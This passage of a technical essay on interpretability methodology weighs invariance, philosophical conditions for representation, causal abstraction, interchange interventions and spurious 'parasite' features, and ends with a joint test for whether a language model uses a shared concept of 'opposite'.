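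Invariance is a good test for information, because a feature that survives rewriting and changes with the relation carries information about more than the wording. An accurate probe alone doesn't guarantee this. But something can carry information without having a concept. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age. Nobody would say that the tree has a concept of age. Carrying information about a property also doesn't settle whether a feature represents that property or another one. *Use and usability* (2026) makes this point about cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, whose activity carries information about several properties of a scene at once. The same can be true of a feature that survives a set of rewrites.

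Invariance says much less about which state produces the answer, since the function vectors that drive answers can change with the format.

The criterion looks most promising when applied to generalization. If a model has seen opposites only in prose during training and then gives them correctly in a table, it must be reusing something. But a feature that doesn't affect the model's output explains none of this success, however invariant it is. The reused state may not be abstract either, because the model might process the table as a kind of quiz and run the routine it uses for quizzes. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) links the alignment of a concept's directions across contexts to how well a probe trained in one context works in another. Later layers have fixed weights, as a trained probe does, so they might benefit from alignment in the same way, but only an intervention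 can show that they do.

### Conditions from philosophy

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on philosophical work to propose three conditions that separate a representation from mere information. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

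Harding proposes a test for each condition. For information, a probe has to succeed on new inputs. For use, an edit has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If an edit to grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was using number. If the edit instead produces "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it has changed the tense and left number intact.

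The test for misrepresentation starts with an error the model makes. For example, a model that judges grammar might wrongly reject "John danced waltzes across the room" because an internal state marks "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting that state toward "noun" should make the model accept the sentence.

An invariant feature easily meets the condition on information but may not meet the condition on use, and the condition on misrepresentation can count against it. If a model gives the right opposite on 90 of 100 paraphrases, a feature with the same value on all 100 cannot explain the ten errors, unless the errors arise in later layers. A feature that switches off on exactly those ten can explain them, yet it scores worse for invariance. Researchers who test only prompts that the model answers correctly will miss this difference.

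*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to including misrepresentation among the criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also prefers a general account that does not depend on the task. Even if the first objection is right, errors are still useful evidence about which feature a model relies on. For experiments, a task-dependent account seems better, since a model may use a concept in one task and not in another.

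Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set conditions for a state that works like a belief by marking sentences as true or false. They propose four:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence, for example from "the cup is to the right of the dog" to "the dog is to the left of the cup".
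- **Uniformity:** one way of decoding the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state to choose its output.

Coherence covers changes of wording and uniformity covers changes of subject, so together they come close to the invariance criterion. But Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak by itself, because rephrasing a sentence is no more likely to change whether most Westerners believe it than whether it is true. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because it makes a representation useful to the people studying the model. They also say neither condition has a general counterpart for linguistic properties such as grammatical number. Their account therefore gives the invariance criterion less support than the resemblance suggests.

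Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar, because the right prediction depends on the model's aims as well as its beliefs. Suppose researchers push a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false". If the model aims to keep its user dry, it should now recommend a newspaper over an umbrella for going out in the rain. But a model that aimed to get its user wet would have recommended the newspaper before the change, because it believed that umbrellas help keep people dry.

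### One concept, several features

A model might have one feature for opposites in English and another for opposites in French. Each feature would fail a translation test, but the model could still have a single concept. Philosophers call it multiple realization when different physical states play the same role, as when a pendulum and a quartz crystal keep time in different clocks. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track truth piecemeal. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of truth.

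For example, let $e$ be the English feature and $f$ the French one. Each is 1 for opposites, −1 for plurals, and 0 when the prompt is in the other language. Later layers use the sum $e + f$ in a "pooling" model, while in a "two-track" model they use $e$ for English prompts and $f$ for French ones. Both models give the same answer to every ordinary prompt.

Suppose we now copy both features from a French prompt about opposites, where $(e, f) = (0, 1)$, into an English prompt about plurals, where $(e, f) = (-1, 0)$. The pooling model reads the sum $e + f = 1$ and gives an opposite. The two-track model reads $e = 0$, which specifies neither task.

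The pooling model has one concept in a fairly strong sense, because either feature puts the later layers into the same state. The sum $e + f$ is also an invariant feature, but a researcher who tested $e$ and $f$ separately would miss it. The two-track model has two routines that happen to give the same output. People may still say it has the concept, but then they are describing its behavior rather than its internal states.

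A researcher could make the swap succeed in the two-track model by adding a translation rule that puts the value of $f$ from a French prompt into $e$ in an English one. But the model itself may not contain that rule.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the workings of a more complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Both the network $L$ and the algorithm $H$ consist of variables that depend on one another. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The requirement is

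$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. In words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same state as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the question is whether both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, then $B_2$ for the second pair, and finally whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. A small network for the task has two units for the first pair:

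$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

These are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$, so $B_1$ corresponds to both units together, and neither unit represents sameness on its own. Two more units do the same for the second pair. When only the first pair matches, the answer is "no". If a researcher then copies in the values of the second pair's units from an input where that pair matches, the network's answer should change to "yes", as the algorithm's does. On this account, the units represent sameness because they play the causal role of the algorithm's variable.

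Agreement under interventions does not by itself say where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version of the theory therefore assigns each variable its own separate part of the network. In trained networks these parts rarely line up with individual neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible map $\phi$ to the activations. They swap some of the resulting coordinates between a source prompt and a base prompt, and then map back:

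$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$, usually a rotation, so that the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of new swaps that produce the right output.

For the relation task, the algorithm might identify the relation, apply it to the word, and write the result in the prompt's language and layout. With causal abstraction, we can use this algorithm to predict the outcome of every swap, which we can't do with invariance alone.

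### When the map does the work

How much a successful swap shows depends on which maps are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it. Roughly, a map can then be built to identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select an activation that produces this answer.

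The problem also arises with maps that researchers can train in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. Nonlinear maps reached a swap accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think that the feature is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

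Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that subspace patching, a linear method, can make a model behave as if a feature had changed when the patch has actually activated a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for opposites and −1 for plurals, but no later layer reads it. The second could switch the answer between the two relations, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt, because the model gets its answer by another route. A researcher patches along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a prompt about opposites into one about plurals:

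$$h' = (-1, 0) + \big[(2, 0) \cdot v\big]\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the model gives an opposite. Patching either coordinate alone would not have changed the output. Patching along the diagonal works because it combines a feature that has no effect on the output with one that can change the output but that the model never normally uses.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that the control does not have to be dormant and that the two directions can concern unrelated concepts. Using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B favored a singular or a plural verb. The number of an English verb doesn't depend on its subject's gender, so nobody would take this for a real feature.

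Their other main case is more misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a plane (a two-dimensional subspace) that seemed to represent whether an addition requires carrying a one. A successful swap from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81, which is what the school method gives if the one isn't carried. But erasing the plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and erasing random planes left it at about 99.1%.

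They also moved activations around the plane and recorded the answers. Activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For subject–verb agreement, a genuine case, activations from singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Checking where ordinary activations lie is therefore an easy way to catch a spurious feature.

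Neither paper rejects swaps altogether. Makelov and colleagues explore what further evidence would show that a patched subspace is faithful to the model. *Parasite Features* also summarizes a reply to them by Wu and colleagues, who argue that a genuine feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that includes such a direction is not necessarily misleading. This seems right, and in the example with two coordinates, the location of ordinary activations would show whether the feature is genuine. If the model wrote the relation along the diagonal, the second coordinate would differ between ordinary prompts about opposites and plurals instead of staying at 0.

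### Holding out rewrites

One possible remedy is to fit the map on some rewrites and test it on others. A map that has only memorized its training prompts should fail that test. In the mango task, the nonlinear map that Sutter and colleagues fitted succeeded on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test names differed from the training names. The test therefore has to include new vocabulary and new formats. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) stresses that the conditions under which researchers learn an abstraction affect how well it generalizes. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about implementation are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction.

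However, the remedy is too strict for some features. The two-track model's English feature produces its English answers but would fail on French prompts. That failure would show that the feature is not general, but a careless researcher might conclude that the model does not use it.

The test is also too lenient in other cases. In the example with a dormant control, the inert coordinate could have the same value in every format. If the control also works in every format, the misleading patch will pass on every rewrite, including held-out ones. Selecting features for invariance may make this mistake more likely, because it favors inert features that distinguish the concepts reliably. Held-out rewrites therefore protect well against an overfitted map, but they do not show that the model normally uses the route.

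### A joint test

These weaknesses differ enough that several tests together can cover most of them. A joint test for the concept of "opposite" could go as follows.

1. Choose rewrites that each vary a named nuisance, such as language, layout, vocabulary or type of answer. Then look for properties that all of them preserve. If part of speech is one, include opposites and past tenses of the same verbs.
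2. Fit the feature on some formats, such as open-ended English and the English quiz. Choose the layer by how well the feature can be read there, and fix the layer and the strength of the intervention before looking at its effects.
3. Check the reading on unseen formats, such as French prompts with new words. Include prompts that the model gets wrong, to see whether the feature changes along with the answer.
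4. Swap the feature between formats at its natural size. A state from a French prompt about plurals, inserted into an English quiz about opposites, should make the model choose the letter next to the plural, if the quiz offers one.
5. Erase the feature on the unseen formats, using an edit fitted only on the familiar ones.
6. Look for side effects on other properties and tasks, and compare them with those of random edits of the same size.

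*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that step 4 needs a better control than a random direction. The prompts in its experiment included a claim that an expert favored a particular wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The experiment tested whether a model uses this hint again when it explains its answer. In one model, a direction that predicted the hinted option very well ($R^2 = 0.95$) also affected the explanation much more than a random direction with matched geometry did.

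A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, although it contained no information about which option the hint had named. The relevant quantity is therefore the difference

$$\text{specific effect} = \Delta(\text{feature}) - \Delta(\text{scrambled control})$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the output. Eftekharizadeh also measured the size of each edit, because two directions of equal length can still move an activation by different amounts. A fourth model passed on one measure, but its edits were not equal in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

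Swapping other concepts provides a further control. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues define the concept that separates two behaviors as the one that, when swapped, changes one behavior into the other for at least some inputs, while swapping any other single concept never does. Here, swapping the relation should turn an opposite into a plural, while swapping the language or the word should not. A real network can't be expected to meet the second requirement without exception, but a large difference between the effects of the two kinds of swap would be good evidence that the model uses the concept.

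The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern, assuming that the controls work and side effects are small.

| Readable in unseen formats | Swaps work across formats | Erasure does damage in unseen formats | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses a shared state for this task |
| Yes | No | No | The feature is inert, or the model uses it for another task |
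| Yes | Yes | No | The swap created a spurious route, or a backup took over after the erasure |
| Yes | No | Yes | The erasure removed correlated information, or the swap moved only part of the state |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model uses a shared state, but the probe read it along a poor direction |
| No | No | No, only in familiar formats | The feature is tied to its format |

If side effects are large, even the first pattern shows only that the edited subspace contains something the model needs. Large side effects will probably be common, since in Mueller and colleagues' experiments, steering a feature that responded to one concept often changed several.

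A failed step is also weaker evidence than a passed one. Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed control means only "not established" for that intervention, at that place and strength. The concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues currently come closest to the second pattern, since patching the attention heads behind them one at a time did not restore the answer. Swapping all the heads together might still succeed, and the heads have not yet gone through the erasure step.

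When swaps work but erasure does no damage, researchers can check whether ordinary activations already lie in the regions that produce their answers. If they do, a backup is the better explanation.

For features tied to a format, the next step is to repeat the swaps at later layers. In the pooling model, the English and French features are separate at first, but a swap made after the model adds them would work in both languages. If swaps between formats don't work at any layer, the model probably has a separate routine for each format.
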